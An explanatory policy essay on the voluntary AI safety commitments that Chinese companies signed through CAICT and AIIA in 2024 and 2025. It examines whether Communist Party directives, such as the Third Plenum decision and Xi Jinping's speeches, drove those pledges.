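# Party-state directives on AI safety and the commitments of Chinese AI companies

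## The companies' safety pledges and the bodies behind them

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese technology companies, including Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺). They promised to test their models before release, put someone in charge of safety and tell the public what their systems can and cannot do. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body under government guidance, issued the voluntary pledge. A longer revised version followed in July 2025 at a conference in Shanghai.

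Both texts came soon after statements from the top of the Chinese Communist Party. Five months before the first, the party's Central Committee had called for an oversight system to keep AI safe. Three months before the second, Xi Jinping had spoken of "unprecedented" risks from AI. Statements like these, in which the party's top leadership sets a goal for officials to carry out, are called directives, and they carry great weight in the party-state (the party and the government it directs). The company pledges may have been a response to these directives, but the Chinese text also resembles a set of promises that sixteen AI companies, nearly all of them foreign, made at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. It is also possible that drafting of the Chinese pledges was already under way and that the party's statements only endorsed it.

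### The commitments of December 2024

The commitments were drafted by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees the technology industry. CAICT states in its research report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), that it researched, drafted and issued them through AIIA in December 2024.

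The exact day of the launch is less certain. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing social enterprise that follows the field closely, gives 24 December. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, dates its English copy of the text, China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), to 1 December. That looks like a placeholder for the month, because the archive also dates TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) to 1 September, when it came out on 9 September. So 24 December is the better date, though it rests on one source. Neither Concordia AI nor CAICT connects the launch with any particular event.

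Most of the large Chinese developers of AI models are on the first list of signatories. The big internet and hardware companies on it are Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Ant Group (Alibaba's payments affiliate) and ByteDance, which signed through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. Four younger companies make large language models: DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. (The English copy translates some registered names literally, calling DeepSeek "DeepQuest" and 01.AI "Zero One Everything", and it lists MiniMax under the name of its Shanghai company, Xiyu.) Four others became known in an earlier wave of AI: iFlytek for speech recognition, SenseTime and Megvii for computer vision, and Fourth Paradigm for machine learning for businesses. The other signatories are the security software company 360 and two state-owned telecoms operators, China Mobile and China Telecom, the latter through its AI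 subsidiary.

China Unicom, the third big state telecoms operator, did not sign in December, and neither did Moonshot AI, Baichuan or ModelBest, three start-ups that build large models. The start-ups' absence is not obviously due to a lack of interest in AI safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, reports that their chief executives and Zhipu's all discussed the subject on stage at a Beijing conference in June 2024. Baichuan's chief executive compared human-level AI to nuclear bombs in its capacity to cause extinction. Zhipu, which had already signed in Seoul, was the only one of the four companies to sign in December.

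The text has six clauses. The first commits each company to name a person responsible for safety, set up a specialist team, fix its own risk baselines, manage risk from development through to deployment, and provide suitable safeguards when it releases a model as open source. The second commits companies to red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out how it fails, before each release or update, and to checking large models for reliability in fields such as medicine and law. The third covers data, and includes detecting attempts to poison training data and encrypting what users upload. The fourth applies ordinary cybersecurity practice (monitoring, penetration tests, a plan for incidents) to the hardware and software that AI systems run on. The fifth commits companies to publish their safety measures and describe each model's abilities, limits and risks. The sixth commits them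 to research frontier risks, with AI agents and robots as the examples, and to share what they find.

These clauses set no numbers or deadlines and provide no penalty for breach. Each company's risk baselines are whatever it considers "realistic". The preamble describes the text as a code of conduct and places the signatories under "the oversight of all stakeholders", which in practice leaves the follow-up to CAICT. Concordia AI reported that CAICT asked the companies to send in details by 15 March 2025, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety evaluations. Concordia AI took the request as a sign of serious intent but noted that there was no binding means of enforcement.

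### The framework of July 2025

The second text, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework (中国人工智能安全承诺框架), was launched at a much grander event. According to CAICT's announcement, reposted by the Chinese security news site 安全内参 (2025), the launch took place on the afternoon of 26 July 2025, at a plenary meeting on AI development and safety during the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and David Patterson, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, attended. A vice-mayor of Shanghai spoke, as did the head of a centre under the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning body. Premier Li Qiang had opened the conference for the second year running. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), nobody of his rank had attended before 2024.

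The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) hosted the plenary. It is a network of Chinese institutes that had presented itself in Paris that February as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Yu Xiaohui, president of CAICT, released the framework together with representatives of Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), another think tank under MIIT. The framework keeps the structure of the 2024 commitments, adds a promise to guard against misuse in high-risk settings and ends with a new seventh clause on international cooperation.

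Published accounts conflict on who, if anyone, signed the updated text. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that five companies that had not signed in December 2024 signed the update. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) reports that some important companies, "notably including DeepSeek", were absent from the second round. These claims are compatible, since five newcomers could have joined while DeepSeek stayed away, but both assume that a second round of signing took place. The framework may instead have been a plan for future work that CAICT had not yet asked any company to sign.

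CAICT's publications partly support the last reading. Its July 2025 announcement names the four institutions that released the framework but no companies. The preamble lists the members of CnAISDA as the framework's initiators, and the founding members that Concordia AI lists are universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks. Yet most of the clauses make sense only for an organisation that trains and releases models. CAICT seems to address this mismatch by bringing companies in through the earlier text, since it planned to work with the signatory companies ("签署企业") on disclosure and testing to put the framework into practice.

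CAICT's January 2026 report is clearer. It counts 22 companies as signatories of the December 2024 commitments but lists none for the July 2025 framework, whose release CAICT led. The 17 first signatories and the five newcomers in Zhang and colleagues' paper add up to 22, so the newcomers very probably added their names to the original text. At least one seems to have done so by July 2025, because CAICT says that 18 companies disclosed their safety practices under the 2024 commitments that month. Another reason not to rely on the paper here is that the phrases it quotes from the 2024 commitments do not appear in AGORA's English copy, so they may come from another translation or another document.

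DeepSeek signed in 2024, and CAICT mentions no withdrawal. Its absence in 2025 would be significant only if other companies had signed a separate list that it declined to join. CAICT's two accounts contain no such list, but they do not quite rule one out, because "signatory companies" in the announcement could, at a stretch, mean companies that had signed the framework itself. Most likely, as of January 2026, 22 companies had signed the 2024 text, and the framework was an expanded version that state institutions had endorsed but companies had not separately signed.

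CAICT's January 2026 report describes no further revision. The format is still used for other subjects. In July 2026, 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest from a state engineering centre for industrial control security, listed a new self-discipline pact on how AI agents handle personal information.

### From the Central Committee to the industry alliance

Several layers of organisation separate party documents from company promises. At the top is the Central Committee, whose roughly two hundred full members are elected by a party congress every five years. Day-to-day power lies with the Politburo, the party's 24 most senior officials, and above all with its seven-member Standing Committee, which Xi leads as general secretary. The State Council, China's cabinet, runs the government under Premier Li Qiang, who also sits on the Standing Committee. The party also has its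 own policy commissions, including one for science and technology headed by Ding Xuexiang, another member of the Standing Committee.

MIIT is the ministry under the State Council that matters for the pledges. CAICT is a public institution under MIIT, and Concordia AI describes it as perhaps the most prolific publisher on AI governance among the government-backed think tanks. AIIA is a consortium whose members are mostly companies. AI Frontiers describes it as a part of CAICT, while Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, describes it as a consortium that MIIT guides. Each description is partly right, since CAICT serves as the alliance's secretariat and Yu Xiaohui is both president of CAICT and secretary-general of AIIA. CAICT usually writes the texts that the alliance issues.

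Singer (2025) argues in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the pledges' origins give them more force than their wording suggests, because industry initiatives in China tend to stay close to what the government wants. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups under CAICT officials produced recommendations and an industry self-discipline pledge, which he writes became the foundation for binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If he is right, a company that signs an AIIA text has reason to treat it as an early draft of regulation.

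Large companies also help shape the guidance they later receive. CAICT's January 2026 report, for example, thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile, all signatories, for guidance and support in preparing it. A chain of command therefore does not by itself prove that a given document started at the top.

Officials do cite the central leadership when they address the alliance, though. GMT8 Press' *The 16th plenary meeting of the Chinese Artificial Intelligence Industry Development Alliance* (2026), a brief news item, reports a speech at AIIA's plenary in Beijing on 3 February 2026 by Gan Xiaobin, a deputy director of MIIT's science and technology department. Gan told members that the ministry was carrying out the Central Committee's plans, with manufacturing as the main field for AI, so the instruction he passed on was about using AI in factories. A pledge that comes through MIIT comes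 from an organisation whose first job is to make industry grow.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has separate, binding authority over AI companies. It is also a party office under a second name. Under rules from 2023, a company must register a chatbot or image generator with the CAC and pass a security assessment before offering it to the public. Concordia AI counted 302 registered services by the end of 2024 and described the procedure as close to licensing, because regulators get access to the model before launch and both the provincial and national offices must approve it. Their questions for the model draw on a technical document by TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, and deal mainly with political content, discrimination and commercial violations.

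TC260's governance framework of September 2024 also covers longer-term risks, namely the misuse of AI in biology and hacking, and loss of human control. MIIT has its own AI standards committee. Jiemian's *China launches AI Standardization Committee* dates the committee's first meeting to 27 December 2024, three days after the companies' pledge if Concordia AI has the pledge's date right. This overlap is typical, because several agencies can claim responsibility for AI safety, and a directive that names none of them leaves each free to present itself as the one implementing it.

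CnAISDA is separate from both lines. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes its emergence as pivotal for China's governance of frontier AI, the most capable models, which could help people build weapons or escape human control. Later in 2025, however, AI Frontiers found that it had no dedicated staff or budget of its own. Its backers had joined existing institutes together, with Tsinghua as the hub, instead of founding a new agency, and it worked mostly with foreign counterparts. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission has confirmed that the government backs it. CAICT belongs to CnAISDA and also runs AIIA's secretariat, which explains how a domestic industry pledge could reappear under the name of a body focused on foreign engagement.

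*AI Policy in China* (Ng, 2024), a talk by a member of Concordia AI, arranges Chinese AI policy in layers, from binding regulation to voluntary measures. The company pledges belong with the voluntary measures. Judging by its text, a company that ignores the pledge risks only some embarrassment, while one that ignores the CAC cannot lawfully offer its chatbot to the public.

### Plenum decisions, study sessions and readouts

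Party directives on AI come in a few standard forms, and the form affects how much one can infer from them. A decision of the Central Committee carries the most weight. The committee holds several full sessions, called plenums, in each five-year term, and by custom the third deals with reform and the economy. The current committee's third plenum met from 15 to 18 July 2024 and adopted a long reform programme, the Third Plenum decision, covering nearly every field of policy. It addresses AI safety in one passage, among other matters of national and public security. Such a decision commits the whole party-state to a goal for years but mostly leaves open which office will act and by when. In its review of 2024, Concordia AI was confident that officials would implement the line on AI oversight but could not say how.

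At a Politburo study session, members hear an expert, often a university professor, lecture on one subject, and Xi then gives his own views. AI safety came up in two sessions in early 2025. The one on 28 February was about public safety in general and touched on AI among other hazards, and the one in April was about AI itself. Study sessions show officials what Xi is paying attention to, and ministries and state think tanks commonly respond with plans and articles of their own, although the sessions issue no legally binding orders.

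Outsiders learn about a session from the readout, the official summary that the state news agency Xinhua publishes. It gives Xi's main points in approved wording and seldom more than a line on what the expert said. The party sometimes prints a fuller version of a speech months or years later, but not always. A company with no inside contacts could not have reacted before the readout was published, but officials and state think tanks may have known what was coming, or even helped to prepare it, which makes cause and effect harder to trace. Because the readout is a summary, a topic's absence from it is only weak evidence that nobody raised it.

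### The word anquan

All these documents use the Chinese word anquan (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". It covers protection from accidents and from attack, and it appears in the Chinese terms for "national security", "food safety" and "cybersecurity". English translators have to choose between the two meanings each time, and their choice can make a text seem to be about a different subject.

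The Chinese word 安全 can mean either safety or security, which makes the titles of the two pledges hard to compare in English. Both Chinese titles contain the phrase 人工智能安全承诺, with "China" and "framework" added in 2025. The first English title refers to "Safety" and the second to "Security and Safety", so an English reader might conclude that security concerns were added between December and July, though the Chinese noun did not change. Translation into Chinese can also hide a real change. When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the new name signalled a change of priorities. CAICT's report has to print the English names to record this, because both would naturally be translated the same way in Chinese.

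The same problem matters more in party documents. The official English version of the Third Plenum decision refers to AI "safety", which Concordia AI noted because translations of some earlier documents had used "security" instead. The choice of word may show how the party's translators wanted foreigners to understand the line. It is much weaker evidence of what the Chinese sentence requires of officials, who read anquan and can apply it to politically unacceptable chatbot answers, stolen data, or a model that helps somebody make a pathogen. The CAC's registration test and the red-teaming in the companies' second clause are both anquan assessments. The shared word is therefore almost no evidence of a link between a directive and a pledge, and a comparison has to look at the particular hazards each one names.

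The timing and content of the pledges need explaining. AIIA brought seventeen companies together in December 2024, five months after the plenum and seven after the Seoul summit, and CAICT returned with a fuller text the following July. The companies promised red-teaming and frontier research alongside data encryption and penetration tests, but they accepted no fixed limits on what their models may do.

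## What China's leaders have said about AI safety, 2018 to 2026

China's leaders called for safe AI six years before the seventeen companies signed their commitments in December 2024. Since 2018 they have returned to the subject many times, in party decisions, closed meetings and speeches to foreign audiences, and their wording has slowly become more specific. The statements differ in rank and audience, which affects how much pressure each could have put on a company.

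### From the 2018 study session to the 2023 initiative

The Politburo held its first study session on AI on 31 October 2018. The government had published a national AI development plan the year before, and an anonymous analyst writing for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, presumes the session was meant to explain how officials should carry out the plan. The leaders wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). The phrase appears in the *Forum* on the second such session, a set of expert comments gathered by DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy. In 2018, DigiChina had translated the first word as "secure".

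"Controllable" is just as hard to define. In Chinese policy, a controllable chip or operating system is one that does not depend on foreign suppliers. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024) that when senior leaders used the 2018 phrase, the context suggested they meant national security and sovereign control over AI rather than the technical safety of AI systems.

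Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, gave the 2018 lecture to the Politburo. Three years later he co-wrote a paper on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. It warned that a system able to improve itself would end in catastrophe unless people took sufficient countermeasures. Outsiders cannot tell whether he raised this concern with the Politburo. The 2018 phrase has stayed in use, and Xi repeated it in 2025. When it appears in a company document, the writers may have taken it from any of several speeches or used it out of habit.

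Xi addressed his next major statement, the Global AI Governance Initiative, to foreign governments. He announced it on 18 October 2023 in his opening speech at the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The date and occasion come from China Social Science Network's *为全球人工智能治理提供中国方案* (2024), an official commentary on China's approach to global AI governance. The initiative is a short list of principles, one of which is to "ensure that AI always remains under human control".

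Xi's advisers had already used almost the same words. In September 2021 an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology, chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, published six ethical norms for AI, which included a demand that AI always stay under human control. Sheehan thinks the top leadership adopted that principle with the 2023 initiative. According to ChinaTalk, Xue has also lectured at three Politburo study sessions, which gave him direct access to the leaders. The episode shows that wording can pass from experts to Xi as well as from Xi to companies.

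The 2023 principles contain no instructions for Chinese companies. A few weeks after their release, a vice-minister of science and technology attended Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and signed its declaration on risks from the most capable models. Sheehan was cautious about both the principles and the signing. The declaration imposed no new requirements, and Chinese officials had a reason to sign it apart from safety, because they feared that other countries would write the international rules without them. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, Premier Li Qiang called human control over AI a red line, according to Concordia AI.

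Chinese institutions nevertheless treated the initiative as an authority for domestic work. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024), an article from a research group that studies Chinese political language, traces the idea of an AI safety oversight system to the initiative. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, TC260 published its governance framework in September 2024 as part of implementing the initiative. In December 2024, the month it issued the companies' commitments, CAICT also published a report on AI risk governance that opens with Xi's 2023 call to make AI safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer. If a party statement influenced the drafters of the commitments, it was not necessarily the most recent one.

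### The Third Plenum decision

The Third Plenum decision of July 2024 ranks above any of these speeches. In the official English version, *Further Deepening Reform Comprehensively to Advance Chinese Modernization* (2024), the CPC Central Committee promises to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates the Chinese (建立人工智能安全监管制度) more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system."

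AI is a minor subject of the decision. Bit Wise, in *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, counted four mentions of it in a 50-page text with about 300 reform measures. The first lists AI with quantum technology, biomedicine and other strategic industries that the state should support. Another concerns cooperation with Belt and Road countries. Generative AI appears in item 40, on the governance of cyberspace, near passages on online content and public opinion. The sentence on safety is in item 51.

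Item 51, in the chapter on national security, deals with what the English text calls "public security governance". It covers emergency response and disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drug safety, and biosafety. Its last sentence pairs stronger cybersecurity with oversight of AI. Sheehan infers from this position that the party had in mind large-scale threats to the public, comparable to natural disasters, industrial accidents or epidemics. He is confident that the sentence does not refer to chatbot output, because generative AI is covered separately in item 40. An interviewee told China Media Project that this was the first time such a senior document had treated AI safety as a matter of public safety instead of content. The interviewee also thought the leadership had stopped seeing AI mainly as a public opinion problem that it could leave to the CAC.

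AI's position in the decision supports the inference but does not prove it. The decision mentions AI in the same sentence as cybersecurity, which the CAC oversees, and the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, soon explained the decision in terms of his agency's work. He told Xinhua on 12 August 2024 that China would write standards for safety testing and emergency response. According to Concordia AI's summary of the interview, the misuse he wanted to prevent was leaks of personal information, fake information and violations of intellectual property. He also promised to strengthen China's own large models and computing power. The summary does not mention disasters on the scale of an epidemic.

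A more authoritative explanation came from the party's own study material. *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution* is a question-and-answer book from Study Press and Party Building Books Publishing Press, which belong to the party's propaganda and personnel departments. The answer to Question 97, on why China needs a regulatory system for AI safety, gives three reasons.

The compilers first point to the speed of the technology, writing that large models have made a breakthrough and that AI may change employment, strain law and ethics, invade privacy and upset the norms of international relations. Earlier industries grew first and dealt with the damage later, but the compilers want AI to develop under governance from the start, without "extensive growth at the expense of safety". This is a strong position for a party that usually puts growth first, though the same answer calls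 AI an important engine of high-quality development.

The compilers' last reason is foreign policy. They list American safety standards, European regulation and the British summit as steps others have already taken. They argue that China should take part in this work and lead it, and that the 2023 initiative has already supplied a blueprint. Ng noticed how favourably the passage refers to the foreign measures. The passage makes it harder to treat party directives and foreign examples as rival causes of the companies' pledges, since the party itself gives foreign regulation as one reason for its directive.

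The answer to question 97 does not mention AI-assisted weapons or systems that escape human control. The party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, came closer to those subjects in an opinion article published in the weeks after the decision, which stressed the safety risks of large models. In Sheehan's translation, the writer called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for ways to keep general-purpose large models safe and controllable. An opinion article there has less authority than a Central Committee decision, but the editors were unlikely to print one that contradicted the party line. Officials who read all three explanations in August 2024 could have concluded that their job was to protect personal data, protect employment or fund research on the most capable models.

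In a social media thread that Bit Wise quotes, Sheehan called the decision "the clearest indication we've seen" that worries about AI safety had reached the top of the party. Ng ranked it among the strongest public signals of the leadership's concern. Both said its practical meaning was unclear. The Central Committee set a 2029 deadline for all the reforms in the decision, but it did not say which agency would oversee AI or which risks mattered most, and it did not ask companies to promise anything. "Oversight" in the Chinese sentence means supervision by the state, and question 97 likewise concerns regulation. The closest thing to a basis for voluntary pledges is a line in the study book about "forward-looking prevention", which could describe almost any precaution.

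Between the plenum and the April 2025 study session, leaders also spoke about AI risk to foreign audiences. Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. In a speech at Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang of the Standing Committee compared AI safety measures to the brakes on a car. He described disorderly competition over AI as a "gray rhino", a danger that is both likely and large, and recommended learning from how the United Nations had handled nuclear security and biosafety. His comparison with nuclear and biological hazards suggests that at least one leader was thinking about more than data leaks and fake news.

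### The April 2025 study session

Xi chaired the second Politburo study session on AI on 25 April 2025. Xinhua's readout, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), reports him saying that AI brings an unprecedented opportunity for development and also "unprecedented risks and challenges". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated it. Xi tells officials to speed up work on laws, policies, application standards and ethical rules, and to build systems for "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response". He also repeats the 2018 formula of safe, reliable and controllable AI.

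That paragraph is one of six that report Xi's remarks after the expert's lecture. The four before it are about development. Xi wants China to catch up in basic research, master high-end chips and the software that AI systems run on, and use its large stores of data and many factories. He also promises help through taxation, government procurement and education. The final paragraph is about international cooperation, especially with developing countries. The readout's headline covers only self-reliance, practical applications and "orderly development". An official or company manager who read the whole text would have found much more to do on chips and applications than on safety.

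Still, a full paragraph on safety was unusual. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI write in the DigiChina collection that readouts at this level normally include a sentence or two on safety. Wagner and Zhou also write that Chinese leaders had never before called the risks of AI "unprecedented", but they think the speech amplified existing policy. Xi did not say which risks he meant, mention a particular technology such as large language models, or describe an accident or attack.

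Specialists disagreed about how much of a change the session marked. Singer called the remarks Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far and took the list of measures as a sign of "imminent regulatory action". He also thought the speech gave more credibility to CnAISDA, which was then two months old. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how closely the readout matched the party's earlier messages, despite great changes in the technology. She found nothing in it about generative AI, reasoning models or artificial general intelligence. To her, the choice of lecturer seemed to confirm the lack of interest in these topics, because Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, had made his career in computer vision and pattern recognition, which were not the fields behind the recent boom.

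ChinaTalk's analyst compared the 2018 and 2025 readouts and found support for both views. Most themes were the same, including weakness in basic research and confidence in China's data and market, but the language on risk was new and more specific than the plenum's. The analyst also judged Zheng differently. Zheng had warned that AI was a double-edged sword and that technology had caused disasters for humanity before, so both experts who have briefed the Politburo on AI had spoken publicly about its dangers. Party staff choose such lecturers carefully and work with them for months, with as many as three rehearsals, to fit the lecture to the leader's priorities. Zheng's reputation is therefore some evidence of what Xi wanted the Politburo to hear, though probably more about robots and industrial applications than about catastrophe.

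One professor reported that a 2013 session took more than three months to prepare. If the 2025 session took as long, planning began around January, when DeepSeek's models had just made China's progress in AI famous, and some people inside the party-state would have known weeks in advance that Xi was going to speak about AI. According to ChinaTalk's analyst, such sessions seldom introduce new policy, but ministries sometimes quote them much later, as MIIT did in its 2021 guidance on blockchain, which cited a 2019 session.

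Some of Xi's vocabulary may have come from Chinese safety researchers. ChinaTalk's analyst thought it resembled the documents that CnAISDA distributed in Paris in February, which listed early-warning thresholds for catastrophic AI risks among the network's priorities. If so, Xi endorsed an idea that the experts had already written down. Singer traced Xi's description of AI as an "international public good" to a statement that Chinese and foreign scientists issued in Venice in 2024. The ChinaTalk analyst was more doubtful about this link. The scientists meant that research on AI safety benefits everyone and deserves public support, whereas Xi meant that AI itself could enrich poorer countries, many of which might get it from China.

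The regulation that followed was milder than Singer's phrase suggested. In the months after the session, lawmakers did not treat a separate AI law as urgent, according to an analysis summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. When the legislature took up an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, its spokesman explained the AI provisions in the April readout's words, as healthy and orderly development that is "beneficial, safe and fair", China Daily's *Nation to update cyber law to strengthen AI oversight* (2025) reported. The amendment created no new binding duties for AI developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Officials had clearly adopted Xi's wording, but the legal result fits Toner's emphasis on continuity better than Singer's phrase.

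### The five-year plan and Xi's speeches of 2026

The next statements came in China's regular planning documents. The Central Committee adopted its proposals for the 2026–2030 plan in October 2025, and the National People's Congress, the legislature, approved the plan in March 2026. Such proposals set out for ministries and provinces what the plan should contain. The plan then gives officials a reason to ask for money and staff, so a few words on AI safety can have practical effects even where they create no duty for companies.

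In *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, its account of the March 2026 meetings, Concordia AI considered explicit language on AI governance the most notable addition compared with earlier years and thought more regulation might follow in 2026. In its own report, the National Development and Reform Commission called for progress on AI legislation and faster work on a framework to prevent and control AI safety risks, which was only slightly more specific than its brief reference the year before. The report ranks below the plan, but AI companies have reason to read it because the commission has a large say over computing infrastructure and data policy.

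In January 2026, after the party's proposals and before the final plan, Xi returned to the subject at a Politburo study session on future technologies. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum* on the July 2026 World AI Conference that Xi "sounded the alarm" at the session about losing control, but with reference to future technologies in general. Xi was again addressing the Politburo and, through the readout, the officials below it.

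Xi discussed AI in two speeches in July 2026. At a national science and technology conference, he gave AI safety more attention than usual, according to Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy. A few days later he gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, held from 17 to 20 July. It was his first in-person speech there and his most extensive public treatment of AI. His fullest earlier remarks on AI had reached the public only as readouts, but he gave this speech publicly, to an audience of Chinese officials, companies and foreign delegations.

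In Shanghai, Xi spoke of "loss of control" (失控), which Arcesati believes is his first known use of the term about AI in particular. She interprets it as a warning that AI systems might go wrong and act in ways people did not intend. AI safety researchers also use the term more narrowly, for systems that pursue goals their makers did not choose and that nobody can stop, but Arcesati was not sure that Xi meant this. One day before the speech, the party's leading theory journal published an essay that treated human control more broadly, as the preservation of human judgement and power in a society full of AI.

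Both company pledges predate this speech. CAICT wrote a clause on frontier risks into the commitments of December 2024 and expanded the text in July 2025, before any public statement by Xi had applied the phrase to AI. The closest was the 2023 principle that AI should remain under human control, which sets a goal but does not describe how AI might escape that control. A drafter who wanted a list of hazards would have had to look elsewhere, such as to Chinese scientists, TC260 or foreign documents.

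Xi also distinguished between "inherent and secondary" risks (内生和衍生风险). Inherent risks arise inside an AI system, from its data, design or training. Secondary risks, such as harm to jobs or social order, result from its use. Arcesati thinks the distinction may show concern about flaws in the models themselves, which would move Xi closer to the researchers who worry about how models behave.

The first of these words, "inherent", already had a technical use in China. TC260's September 2024 framework divided AI risks into inherent ones and those that come from applications. According to China Media Project, the inherent risks included reasoning that nobody can inspect, invented answers and poisoned training data. The committee put AI competing with humans for control last among the application risks. If Xi used the word as TC260 did, the phrase is weaker evidence of concern about runaway AI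 than it first appears.

Lu gives more weight to where safety came in the speech. It usually came near the end of leaders' remarks, she writes, often in a single line with other matters of governance. Xi had now placed it prominently and added that an early-warning system was needed. She calls this, together with the science conference speech, a "subtle but meaningful" shift, and attributes it to improvements in Chinese models. When those models lagged behind American ones, officials regarded the dangers of the most capable models as distant and thought rules for particular applications were enough. As the gap closed, she argues, China could no longer claim to lead without engaging with the concerns of other countries. She leaves open whether the motive was strategic or opportunistic.

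Much of the practical content had not changed since 2025. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China lists new laws, technical systems for monitoring risk and emergency response among Xi's requests in Shanghai. Xi had given the Politburo nearly the same list fifteen months earlier. He may have repeated it because he considered the work unfinished or because it had become a standard formula. Schaefer still expected the list to lead to stricter rules, probably through more testing of what models can do before release and tighter limits on what companies may publish.

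In the same speech Xi repeated China's support for open-source AI, which companies release for anyone to download and modify. Schaefer took this to mean Xi was not ready to give up a policy that has spread Chinese models around the world, even though the risks of releasing them grow as they become more powerful. Arcesati noted press reports that Beijing might restrict foreign access to some of these models. She could not tell whether officials feared what the models might do or did not want Chinese technology to leak abroad.

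## The case that party signals drove the pledges

On this view, the seventeen companies signed the pledge in December 2024 because the party's leaders had made AI safety a goal in July. The leaders' few vague words would have given officials around the companies a reason to produce something, and the companies would have found it wise to join in. The Politburo would not have needed to order the pledge or even know about it.

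### From a broad goal to a company promise

Central documents in China vary widely in how much they leave open. In 2011 the State Council capped the country's water use at 670 billion cubic metres a year, divided the total into quotas by region, industry and product, and made compliance part of officials' evaluations. Its 1979 guidelines on rural collective enterprises, by contrast, neither approved nor banned such businesses and told local governments to find what suited local conditions. Between 1978 and 2017 the leadership was vaguest about new industries, such as e-commerce and AI, and most inclined to issue clear prohibitions in public security, finance and land.

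The Third Plenum's sentence on AI appears among measures on public security, but it is as open-ended as guidance for a new industry, so others had to decide what it meant.

Political scientists have studied how lower levels do this. Sebastian Heilmann, a German scholar of Chinese politics, calls the process "experimentation under hierarchy". His 2008 paper, *Experimentation under Hierarchy*, defines it as a way of making policy that legitimises local initiative while the centre keeps final control. His case is the reorganisation of state-owned companies after 1978, where repeated rounds of local trials helped to get around vested interests and ideology that blocked reform. The rural enterprises had a similar history. They did so well that even Deng Xiaoping was surprised, and in 1984 the State Council endorsed them outright.

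In these cases local officials moved first and the centre gave its full approval later. The order may have changed under Xi. Tsai and Lin, in *A Supplement to Heilmann's "Experimentation Under Hierarchy"*, find that in Xi-era industrial innovation, a central document first authorises local governments to write their own policies in the direction it sets, and they then report back on their experience. If AI safety followed this pattern, the plenum decision gave the authorisation, and the company commitments were one of the policies that came after it.

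The comparison is loose because both studies are about local governments, while the offices that took up AI safety in 2024 were mostly national ones in Beijing. But the incentive looks much the same. An agency whose reading of a vague goal becomes the accepted one can expect to run the work that follows and get the staff and budget for it. In the five months after the plenum, the CAC's director explained the decision as a matter for his agency, TC260 published its governance framework, and CAICT brought out the company commitments through AIIA. Competition to fill in the details of a directive would produce roughly this pattern, but so would each office finishing what it was already doing.

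Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* that Politburo study sessions let Xi signal his views to an industry as well as his preferences to the bureaucracy. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, saw the same kind of signaling at the Shanghai conference of July 2026. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, she describes officials on stage using careful language to convey guidance that "companies will interpret and may benefit from aligning with". She was writing about a later event, but the practice she describes is an old one.

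A company may have several reasons to align early, including the government's goodwill. Singer reports that Premier Li Qiang invited DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, to comment on the draft of the government's annual work report, and that the government announced an $8.2 billion fund for AI investment. Liang surely earned his invitation through DeepSeek's models rather than its signature on a safety pledge. Still, with such access and money on offer, few managers would want to refuse a request from a ministry's think tank.

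Another reason to pledge is to head off stricter requirements. A company that has already promised to test its models can argue that a compulsory test is unnecessary, or at least that it should resemble the company's current one. Companies may also want to influence the rules. AIIA's earlier self-discipline pledge came before binding regulation, and a company that remembered this would have preferred to be involved the next time.

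### Government signals and company reports

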